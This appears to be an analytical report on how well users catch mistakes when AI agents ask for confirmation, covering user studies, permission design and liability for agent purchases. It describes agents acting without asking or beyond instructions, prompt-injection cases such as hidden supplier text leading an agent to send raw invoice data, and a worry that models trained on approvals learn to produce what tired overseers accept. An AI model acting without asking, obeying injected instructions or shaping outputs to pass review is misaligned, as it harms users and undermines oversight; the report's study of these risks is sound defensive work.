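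A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the check had failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it may not hold up. If it does, users of reliable agents may miss mistakes, because those usually come after a long series of correct actions.

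### Three ways to miss a mistake

A catch rate treats every approval of a wrong action as the same failure. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how each participant checked the code. Together with the other studies, their results suggest three different kinds of failure.

In six of the 43 cases where the silent defect remained, participants did nothing beyond the compulsory automatic check. People wearing eye-tracking glasses in a laboratory are probably more diligent than people at home. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files while running commands on their computers. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the users had let the agent act without asking them. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often users prevented damage by refusing an action.

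**Looking at the wrong evidence.** Looking at the wrong evidence was by far the most common failure in the programming experiment. In 23 of the 43 cases, participants made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again. In five others, they tested for a specific problem, but not the one the code had. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would miss this fault, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

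The runner could make the same mistake by carefully checking the price and the delivery address. Both are correct, so she may feel she has done her job, but she won't catch the error unless she also thinks to check the size.

In another five cases, participants had produced the evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. A customer can refuse without repairing anything. If those four cases count as catches, the catch rate rises from 39% to 45%.

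Users sometimes notice a fault and accept it. One participant in Microsoft's first study noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes on a website and decided that was good enough. Another saw that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the purpose, and trusted it anyway. The first decision seems reasonable because the list was for the participant's own use, but the second looks more like giving up. Counting approvals alone wouldn't distinguish between them.

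People may also notice something without considering it a fault. In the dark-patterns study, some participants accepted the unnecessary registration because they were used to websites that require an account.

A clearer confirmation request could show the runner the size next to the one on her receipt. It wouldn't help a customer who approves without reading, and would do little for one who has noticed the problem and decided to accept it.

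### How far the results apply to customers

The 39% from the programming experiment doesn't apply directly to consumers, because finding a fault in code takes skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. A customer doesn't need that kind of skill to check her own dinner order, but she is more like a beginner when judging whether a website should receive her phone number.

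Participants who often used AI agents were no better at fixing defects than those who rarely used them. This probably applies to consumers, because someone can delegate tasks for months without learning how to check them, particularly if the agent is usually right.

Professional developers also have ways of overseeing an agent that most customers lack. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, monitor it as it runs and review the result. A developer can usually test code before anyone else uses it, but a customer may not have a chance to review a wrong email before the recipient reads it.

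The tendency to follow the agent's path and trust a plausible process is more likely to be general, because it appeared both among people watching Operator shop and among technology workers checking factual answers. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from an online experiment with 303 people, whose tasks included answering email and planning a trip. The researchers had secretly arranged for the agents to mislead the participants. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything wrong when the only warning was a notice at the start. An alert that interrupted them raised this to about a quarter, but it helped much less when checking took a lot of work, as it did with travel options. These figures come from asking people afterwards what they had noticed, so they don't show how many would have refused an action.

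In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 participants who had to approve or block each action in a simulated day blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond their request. This is the best result among people without a technical background. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants refused 45% of unsafe requests shown in a conventional prompt.

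| Study | People | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 22, nearly all graduates | Watch recordings and skip if they objected | Avoided 54% of manipulations where Operator had asked |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology workers | Say whether a finished answer was right | Recognised 54% of wrong answers |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hand over working code | Fixed 39% of silent defects |
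| Li and colleagues | 303 online participants, many in IT | Complete tasks with a misleading agent | About 9% to 25% noticed something wrong |
| Yan | 34 people outside the software industry | Allow or deny each action | Blocked 59.6% of unrequested actions |

These studies measured different things, so averaging their results would make little sense. None of the results comes near the 98% that OpenAI's estimate for Operator seems to require. People may have done worse in the staged tasks than they would in real use, because they weren't risking their own money or data. But most of the experiments contained far more errors than a customer would meet. Half the answers in Microsoft's third study were wrong, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's simulated day. Finding frequent errors gives people a reason to keep checking, which they would seldom have with a good agent.

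No published study seems to have measured how often customers of a live consumer product refuse wrong or injected actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could presumably count refusals, but they would also need to know which actions were wrong. A refusal rate of 1% could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that customers miss most of them. To find out, a company could plant harmless errors, such as a wrong shoe size in an order that never reaches the shop, in the accounts of consenting customers.

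## Asking fewer and better questions

Participants who had to answer every request in Yan's simulated day spent about eight seconds on each. If a customer spent that long on each request from an agent that made one wrong request in 1,000, she would read for more than two hours for every wrong request she saw. If she blocked 60% of the wrong ones, as those participants did, she would spend nearly four hours for each mistake she stopped, which is too long if the mistake is only a wrong pair of shoes.

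A user who sees many confirmation prompts will probably start skimming them. This is partly a sensible way to save effort and partly habituation, an unplanned decline in attention to a prompt that a person has seen and accepted many times. Each time the user clicks "Allow", the task continues and nothing bad seems to happen. If they refuse a correct action, the task stops and they have to sort it out. Nearly all the feedback they get therefore favours accepting. If they approve a mistake, they may find out days later or never, so the mistake does little to break the habit.

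### What earlier prompts taught people

In 2011, after a user pressed "Download", an Android phone listed the permissions the app requested, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and watched others install apps in a laboratory. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. In the laboratory, 10 of 24 people didn't know the screen listed permissions. Three of those who did know said they used to read the list but had stopped. Phones showed such a list for about 90% of apps, and one woman had gradually stopped worrying about the location permission because so many of her apps requested it.

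Reading the list of permissions didn't help much either. Only 8 of 302 people correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions allowed. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly a third of those who saw it thought the app could charge their credit card. Felt and colleagues recommended naming the risk instead of the technical resource, and dropping warnings about things unlikely to cause harm, such as connecting to a Bluetooth device.

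They saw some hope in the fifth of laboratory participants who knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well, because such people could warn others in app reviews. Agents offer no equivalent, because thousands of people install the same app but only the runner sees what her agent has put in her cart.

Habits also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it blindly. They were less likely to consent when the wording was polite or the button labels presented the choice as voluntary. Users may therefore approve even an agent's first request out of a habit they formed on licence agreements and cookie notices.

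Browser warnings have worked better. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share statistics responded to more than 25 million warnings during ordinary browsing. Users continued past only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, Firefox users continued past 33.0% of warnings and Chrome users past 70.2%.

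The design of the two identity warnings may explain part of that gap. Firefox required three clicks to continue and then remembered the exception by default, while Chrome required one click but showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt also found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

These figures suggest that users are much more careful than they are usually said to be. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) states that people click through more than 90% of identity warnings without reading them. Some laboratory studies of older browsers found rates that high, but neither browser's rate came close in the field.

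Confirmations lack most of what made the malware warnings work. The warnings were almost always right and the correct response was to turn back, whereas confirmations are routine and users should nearly always say yes. Still, the browser results suggest that people would heed an agent that interrupted them rarely and for a good reason. Operator's prompt injection monitor would probably not have met that standard, since most of its warnings were likely false alarms.

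### How agents ask now

For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user frequently or to let software decide in ways the user could barely see or control.

In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve any in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in agent mode, where the agent opened Gmail freely. OpenAI had trained the agent to confirm certain actions, but under its own policy rather than one the user had chosen.

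The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. A draft does little harm, but the only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely, so users had no way to make Claude ask every time.

Academic proposals don't yet offer a finished alternative. Michael and Roesner assessed 21 of them for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

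Much of the evidence on how people respond to agents' confirmation requests comes from coding tools. Their users are mostly programmers, who understand the requests better than a lay user would but can face dozens of them in one task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 file-damage reports, of which 158 describe confirmed harm and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Among the reports that involved user review, most came from users who had turned off confirmation requests, but 31 involved an uninformative prompt, and some involved both problems.

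The uninformative prompts typically showed a command instead of its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Similarly, a confirmation that gives only an attachment's name doesn't show a lay user what the file contains.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in such surveys, so the real figures may be worse. One interviewee complained that having to click every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

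Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate doesn't show that users are inattentive, because a careful user with a good agent would also approve nearly everything. The survey answers are more informative about attention. About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Programmers seem to ration their attention rather than simply lose it, which is a reason to give them fewer requests that don't need it.

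Many products offer an "Always allow" button to spare users repeated prompts. Wang and colleagues object that each click widens what the agent may do, and that no product they examined has a principled way to narrow it again. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may only have been tired or in a hurry.

A refusal can be just as ambiguous. After one programmer refused several of an agent's requests, it stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Someone who stops an agent from emailing her address to a shop presumably doesn't want it to type the address into the shop's web form either, but clicking "Deny" doesn't convey that.

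### Asking only before what the user can't undo

An agent could skip asking for confirmation whenever the user can reverse the action afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, which applies this idea to coding agents. It holds the agent's file changes in a separate area and leaves the originals untouched. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and undo the changes if something looks wrong. The user reviews all the changes at the end and keeps or discards them. YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, such as those containing passwords, because reading them can't be undone.

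With YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from the user with it.

Consumer software already lets an agent move emails to the trash instead of deleting them, or leave a message in the drafts folder. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. For the runner's order, the agent would then ask one question, just before payment, which is what OpenAI already advises developers to aim for.

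The approach works less well outside a computer's file system. Software can't recall an email that another person has already read, and a shop may refuse a return. The user also has to notice the mistake in time to undo it. In about one in six of the damage reports that recorded when the user found out, the user noticed late or not at all. In OpenAI's example of a medication reminder set for the wrong date, the user could correct the date in seconds, but would have to do so before missing a dose. Designers who sort actions by reversibility should therefore also consider how soon the user is likely to see the result.

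People can also start accepting the final review by habit, as they do with other prompts. Reviewing 40 changes together takes fewer clicks than reviewing them separately, but one careless click approves all 40.

### Approving a plan, and checking along the way

With plan approval, the agent asks the user only once, while she still has the task in mind. But the plan for the shoes would include the step "find the size on the receipt", so she could approve a correct plan and the agent could still misread the receipt.

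None of the studies here tested whether people catch more mistakes when they approve a plan. The closest evidence is an experiment by Zhou and colleagues on where to place checks within a task. As Salerno and colleagues summarise it, the 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since an early error can spread and force a restart. Their preference doesn't show that they would have caught such an error.

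Still, a check partway through could suit the runner better than a plan or a final confirmation. The agent could stop after opening the receipt and show her the line with the size, beside the size it is set to order. Choosing when to stop is difficult because an agent that can't detect that it is likely to misread a receipt has no particular reason to stop there. A designer would therefore have to build in the check for every purchase that depends on an earlier document.

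### Writing the rules beforehand

If people answer badly when an agent interrupts them, they might do better by deciding in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry. One group answered all 18 requests in a simulated day. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

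The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond their request, compared with about 60% for people who answered every prompt. The rules also didn't save much time overall, because setting them up took most of the time they saved.

The main reason is that participants mostly chose "ask" rules, which postpone the decision. Of the 140 rules they set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when the agent asked, and the agent took the other 15 automatically under an "allow" rule.

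People who had set rules approved requests for unrequested actions more often than people without rules did. They allowed 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the other group, and the rate was higher for each of the seven actions. For reading private messages, it was 73.9% compared with 35.3%. Part of the difference arises because people who had chosen "never" didn't see the requests and so weren't counted. But this can't explain all of it, since more unrequested actions went ahead in the group with rules even when Yan counted everyone. Perhaps people felt that their rules had already dealt with the danger, but the study can't show why they approved more.

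A firm rule did work, as "never" blocked all 31 unrequested actions it covered. None of the day's tasks required the agent to read private information, so "never" would have been the best choice there and would not have interfered with any task. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", because they didn't know in advance what the tasks would be. Anyone setting up a new agent has the same problem. Elsewhere, "never" also blocked 11 actions that the tasks needed.

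The experiment has some weaknesses. It lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money at risk. Yan added people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among those assigned at random. With only four broad categories, many people may have chosen "ask" because no other answer suited every case. A narrower rule, such as "never send attachments to someone I haven't written to before", might have been easier to commit to.

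Real software would also have to recognise which rule applies. In the experiment, Yan sorted the actions into categories by hand. When she tested a model that sorted software tools into categories from their descriptions, its errors would have left a "never" rule unenforced for 14% of the tools the rule should have covered.

A rule requiring approval doesn't save any decisions for someone setting up an agent, such as a dot owner writing Custom Rules. It is worth having if the agent would otherwise act without asking, but if the owner already knows she would never agree to an action, blocking it outright is better.

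### Showing what an action adds up to

A confirmation request can be accurate and still not reveal a problem that arose in an earlier step. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who knew how the agent had made the file could tell that sending it would break the user's instruction.

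The researchers designed a request that makes this connection for the user. It repeats her instruction word for word and shows exactly what the agent is about to send and to whom. It also states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that this step would send it to the auditor. She can open the records behind this statement. They come from software that logs the agent's actions, so a misled agent can't supply a misleading account. She still has to judge for herself whether the action breaks her instruction.

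A test reported in November 2026 had 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four versions of the confirmation request. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
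| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging them better seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per version, that further improvement could be due to chance. After adjustment, the estimated difference was a drop of 7.9 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from a drop of about 20 points to a rise of about four.

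The new arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the combined statement. The statement also relies on the logging software to trace where a file came from. In a separate test, that software flagged 107 of 120 violations.

Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a rate no customer would tolerate from a real agent. Suppose that 10 requests in 10,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the test. Users shown the full version would stop about three more unsafe actions than users shown the short description, but they would also refuse nearly 600 more legitimate ones. People who rarely met an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds, so the figure of 600 is likely too high, but showing the full version for every action would still be a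 mistake.

Detailed confirmation requests make more sense when there are fewer of them. A user who spent 16 seconds on each of 12 short requests would spend more than three minutes in total. One detailed request takes about half a minute, so an agent that asked only before the step that mattered could show the user much more and still take less of her time.

| Remedy | What it saves | What it can miss |
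|---|---|---|
| Asking only before irreversible actions | Questions about steps the user can reverse | Harm she notices too late, and information that has already leaked |
| Plan approval | Questions during the task | Anything the agent misreads or encounters after the start |
| Rules written in advance | Questions that "allow" or "never" can settle | Whatever "ask" sends back to her, and actions the software puts in the wrong category |
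| Showing the combined effect | The work of reconstructing earlier steps | Long chains of steps, and anything the software failed to record |

### One request, rewritten

Suppose the size 38 has arrived. The runner tells her agent to ask the shop for an exchange and to send only the receipt for this order. The agent saves her whole email conversation with the shop as one file, including an old message in which she explained that she was returning another pair because of a foot operation. Before sending the email, the agent asks, "Allow this action?"

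She can't tell from this what she would be allowing. A better request might read as follows.

> Send this email to the shop?
>
> You said: "Send the receipt for this order and nothing else."
>
> To: returns@shoeshop.example. You have never written to this address before.
>
> Message: "The shoes I received are a 38. Please exchange them for a 39."
>
> Attachment: receipt.pdf, 3 pages. Page 1 is the receipt. Pages 2 and 3 are your email of 4 May about a foot operation. Open the file.
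>
> The agent's reason: The shop's returns page asks for proof of purchase.
>
> You can't take this email back once you send it. If you don't send it, it stays in your drafts.
>
> Send email / Keep as draft

The runner needs no technical knowledge to see that the foot operation doesn't belong there. Her own instruction appears a few lines above it, so she doesn't have to remember what she asked for. The buttons are labeled with the two outcomes, and the second lets her refuse without losing the agent's work.

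Software outside the model should fill in the recipient, message and attachment in the confirmation request from what the agent is about to send. If the file or address changes after the user agrees, the software should ask again. The reason for sending can only come from the agent, so the request labels it as the agent's. An agent that has been tricked may pass on an attacker's excuse, as Claude did with the "mailbox hygiene" email.

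The new wording still hides several possible errors. If the agent took the address from a fake returns page, the address will look as plausible as the real one. The notice about a new recipient would usually appear for the real address too, because most people have never written to a shop's returns desk.

The receipt might be for the wrong order. If the runner bought two pairs that month, "Page 1 is the receipt" would be true of either receipt, and she would have to open the file to see which one it was. An order number in the request would help only if she knew the right number.

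The description of the attachment could also be incomplete. If the agent had typed a summary of the old email into a new document, the software might not have recognised the source. The request covers only this email, so she would not learn from it if the agent had already entered her phone number in a form on the returns page.

Even a good confirmation request loses its effect if a user sees it 20 times a day. She would soon know where the "Send email" button was and stop reading the lines above it. The agent could reserve the full request for emails with attachments or new recipients, and send other emails after a delay during which she can cancel. But the resignation letter that an Atlas agent sent in OpenAI's test went to the user's chief executive, and OpenAI mentions no attachment, so the letter could still have gone out after a countdown that the user might not have been there to see.

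## Who answers for an approval

Suppose the agent asked the runner to approve her order on a screen that showed the shoe, the total and her card, but not the size. She approved it, and the wrong size arrived, a 38. The shop sent what the order specified. The agent had misread the receipt, but it can't refund her. In his comments on Atlas, Willison said he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because a friend who abused that trust would face social consequences, whereas an AI system can't be held accountable. Some person or company therefore has to answer for the wrong size.

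One objection to user confirmation is that it tends to leave this responsibility with the runner, who is in the worst position to judge the risk. The company that built the agent chose when it asks and what the request shows, and it has the test results. OpenAI knew, for example, that the first Operator failed to ask in about 8% of the cases where it should have. To its credit, OpenAI published that figure, but in a safety report few shoppers will read. The runner sees one screen, perhaps for a few seconds, about a task she delegated so she wouldn't have to follow it. When she presses the button, the software may store her approval, as ChatGPT Wallet does for each purchase, and the agent's misreading then looks like her decision.

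The measured catch rates strengthen the objection. If people stop only about half of the wrong actions they see, a company can predict that its customers will approve many mistakes.

### Whether users can learn to judge the risk

The objection would be much weaker if customers could learn to recognise a bad request. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, hoped for something like this when he described the protections in Atlas in October 2025. He compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and thought it was important for everyone to understand responsible use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had similarly acknowledged new risks at the launch of ChatGPT agent that July and expected that people would need to learn how to use agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent*.

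Willison answered that the average computer user never "really got the hang of staying clear of computer viruses". He thought viruses had been controlled much better on phones, where the operating system tightly restricts what software can do. If he is right, the history of viruses supports restricting agents more than educating their users.

Besides education, Stuckey listed model training, systems that detect attacks, and a rapid response to new attack campaigns. Willison particularly liked the rapid response because OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new patterns. A customer sees only what happens to her own agent. This advantage also supports the objection, because OpenAI can learn about an attack from thousands of cases while the runner may be seeing it for the first time.

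Anyone can learn to use the logged-out mode or to give an agent a narrow task, and neither requires recognising an attack. It is much harder to teach people to notice that an ordinary-looking order is wrong. Users also need safeguards that work as described, and Willison couldn't get watch mode to turn on at his bank's site.

### Whether using agents makes people worse at checking them

Experience overseeing an agent might even make users worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets. The operator is then least prepared in the rare moments when she is needed.

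An AI agent produces steps faster than anyone can review them, so the user approves one request after another and quickly loses track of what the agent is doing. Over months or years, she may also lose the skill to do the task herself, and with it the ability to tell when the agent has done it badly. Mitchell and colleagues think that users should share the work of oversight with developers and the organisations that deploy agents, but that it currently falls almost entirely on users.

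The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model on them, that model may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. In that case, a customer's careless approvals would make the next version of her agent harder to check. The paper doesn't show that this has happened in a consumer product.

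The paper argues a position using evidence from related settings, including developers overseeing coding agents and people writing essays with a chatbot. This evidence only partly applies to the runner. Having an agent do her shopping won't make her forget her shoe size, but loss of skill seems a more serious worry for jobs such as comparing insurance policies, where people learn what to look for by doing it. Losing track of the task happens faster and applies to her directly.

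Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that developers and employers could adopt. Developers could have the user write down her own view before she sees the agent's proposal, offer her several options instead of one, or ask her at an important moment what she is assuming when she approves. They could also let software check whatever needs no judgement, and plant known errors to see whether she catches them. Employers could train overseers, give them breaks, rotate them between tasks and reward careful checking. They could also make sure that whoever approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it.

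Most of an employer's duties have no equivalent at home. Nobody schedules the runner's breaks, and she can't be a disinterested overseer of her own shopping. Only the company that sells the agent could take over these duties. It could, for instance, slow down a customer who approves every request within a second. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of surveillance. A company that knows when its customers have stopped paying attention could also use that knowledge to sell them things.

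Mitchell and colleagues respond to the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. To the argument that better explanations will solve the problem, they reply that explanations can also increase misplaced trust. This fits the Microsoft experiment, in which a clearer display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

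The third counterargument is that better-aligned models will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues say this hasn't been shown, but the evidence for everyday tasks now tends to support it. In OpenAI's September test, GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors without a confirmation policy than its predecessor made with one. Better models reduce the number of bad approvals, but they don't determine who is responsible for the rest.

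### What users agree to

OpenAI's current *Service terms*, updated on the day it announced ChatGPT Wallet, put that responsibility on the user. The section on dots and other agentic features reads, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." The user must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. Users are responsible for transactions too, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider.

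Anthropic's safety page for Claude in Chrome has a similar clause: "You remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude". Its examples include published content, messages and changes to data.

Neither clause depends on whether the user approved the action. Under these terms, a user whose agent sent a resignation letter without asking would be as responsible as if she had read the letter and pressed "Send". Contrary to the objection, then, a confirmation doesn't shift contractual responsibility to the user, because the user already has it under the terms. But it does change the evidence, since a user who approved the action has to explain why and can't point out that the agent never asked.

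The duty of oversight also fits poorly with an always-on agent, whose owner can't review everything it does without losing most of the benefit. To decide how much she should review, she would need to know how often a dot goes wrong on the kind of task she has given it, and OpenAI is far better placed to know that.

### What an approval is worth in a payment dispute

OpenAI's terms don't determine a customer's rights against her bank. If the runner lived in the United States and had paid with a debit card, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, would apply. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access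 to her account. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines that means of access as a card, a code or anything else she can use to start a transfer.

If the runner approved the order, she would struggle to call the payment unauthorised, because she authorised it while mistaken about the size. Her complaint is about the goods or the agent, and the rule on unauthorised transfers wasn't designed for that.

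Her position might be little better if the agent had bought the shoes without asking. *Regulation and Compliance*, an online guide to agent payments, quotes the official commentary on consumers who give someone access and authority to make transfers. If that person "exceeds the authority given", the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised and the consumer bears the loss. The guide applies the same reasoning to AI agents. This is an interpretation, because the commentary refers to a person and software may not count as one. If a bank adopted it, the runner couldn't recover the money from the bank by proving that she had told the agent not to buy.

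According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, the exclusion for access that a consumer gives someone else doesn't apply when a thief tricks her into sharing her account details, so the thief's transfers can still be unauthorised. Prompt injection doesn't clearly fit either case, because the attacker deceives an agent to which the consumer willingly gave access. She could argue that the attacker initiated the payment, and the bank could answer that her agent did. If she had pressed "Approve", the bank could also argue that she authorised the payment herself.

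OpenAI's terms can't take away her statutory protection. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that no agreement may make a consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. But this limit protects her only if the transfer counts as unauthorised.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, but Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* warns that banks treat an agent's purchase as one the customer authorised. It names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* dates that protection to April 2026 and calls it the first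 of its kind from a card scheme. The protection shows that a company can choose to cover such losses. Kiplinger also suggests giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance, which caps the loss even if the customer misreads every approval request.

### What the record should contain

The outcome of a dispute also depends on what the companies recorded. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task she gave the agent.

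Luitel wants a record that links the user to a specific agent and the limits of a specific task, and that the shop and the payment service can verify. The user would approve a structured version of her instruction before the agent started, and software would check each action against it. Anyone investigating a dispute could then see whether the provider had mistranslated her instruction or the agent had ignored it.

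The record's value to the runner would depend on what it contains. A company that keeps only the approval keeps the evidence least favourable to its customer. In her case, the record would show only that she approved a pair of running shoes for €110, which helps the shop. If it also included her request for the same size, the receipt showing a 39, and the order for a 38, it would show where the mistake began.

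The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that users have formally authorised to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user delegated authority. Fortune reports that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies involved.

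### What the authorities have said so far

British authorities have acknowledged that the payment rules may not suit AI agents. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026) notes that the UK's main payment regulations predate AI and asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, had announced in March that it would consider whether new rules were needed, according to Payment Expert (2026). Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the central difficulty is deciding when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave it.

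The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law, has gone further towards an answer. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns, much like Mitchell and colleagues, that people who keep delegating may become less able to detect errors. It then describes an imaginary service whose agent shops and manages bills for a customer. Among the safeguards it lists are mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions", presumably for the business that provides the service. If so, the CMA wants both safeguards, and a business couldn't use the confirmation step to escape liability. The example is only illustrative and creates no right to a refund.

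The CMA's guidance for businesses is firmer but covers a different situation. As Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises it, a business answers for an AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This would help the runner if a shop's agent misled her about the size, but it doesn't clearly settle what OpenAI owes her when her own agent misreads a receipt.

At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that when an AI provider's software exceeds its instructions, the provider should bear the losses rather than the customer, PYMNTS reports. That is one official's opinion, and many in the audience probably welcomed it, since banks wouldn't bear those losses either.

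### Which responsibility belongs to the user

The companies have a good reply to part of the objection. Only the runner knows whether she would accept the shoes in blue, or whether €118 is too much now that she has seen the price, and OpenAI could not learn this through testing. Her consent also matters apart from the errors it catches, because the money and the personal information are hers. An agent that never asked would be making decisions she is entitled to make, even if it was nearly always right. And if companies had to refund every purchase a customer approved and then regretted, they would probably ask more questions or refuse more tasks, and honest customers would pay for dishonest claims.

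The companies also don't rely on the user alone. Anthropic lists seven layers of protection for Claude in Chrome, and only two of them, permissions and confirmations, involve the user's decisions. The others include training the model, scanning web content and screening actions automatically. Anthropic can fairly cite these layers against the charge that it leaves safety to its customers. But they do little to justify its terms, which hold the customer responsible when the layers fail, even though Anthropic designs and operates all seven.

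An approval is good evidence that the user accepted what she could see and judge, but not that she accepted anything the screen left out. The table applies this test to the shoe order as a matter of fairness, not current law.

| What happened | What her approval shows | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| She approved a blue pair and later wished she had chosen black | That she accepted blue | The user |
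| The request left out the size | That she wanted these shoes at this price | The company that designed the request |
| Hidden text sent the agent to a fake shop with a plausible name | That the name looked genuine to her | The company, which can look for the attack across all its users |
| The price rose between her approval and the order | That she accepted the lower price | The company, whose software could have checked again |
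| The agent ordered without asking | Nothing, since she never gave one | The company |
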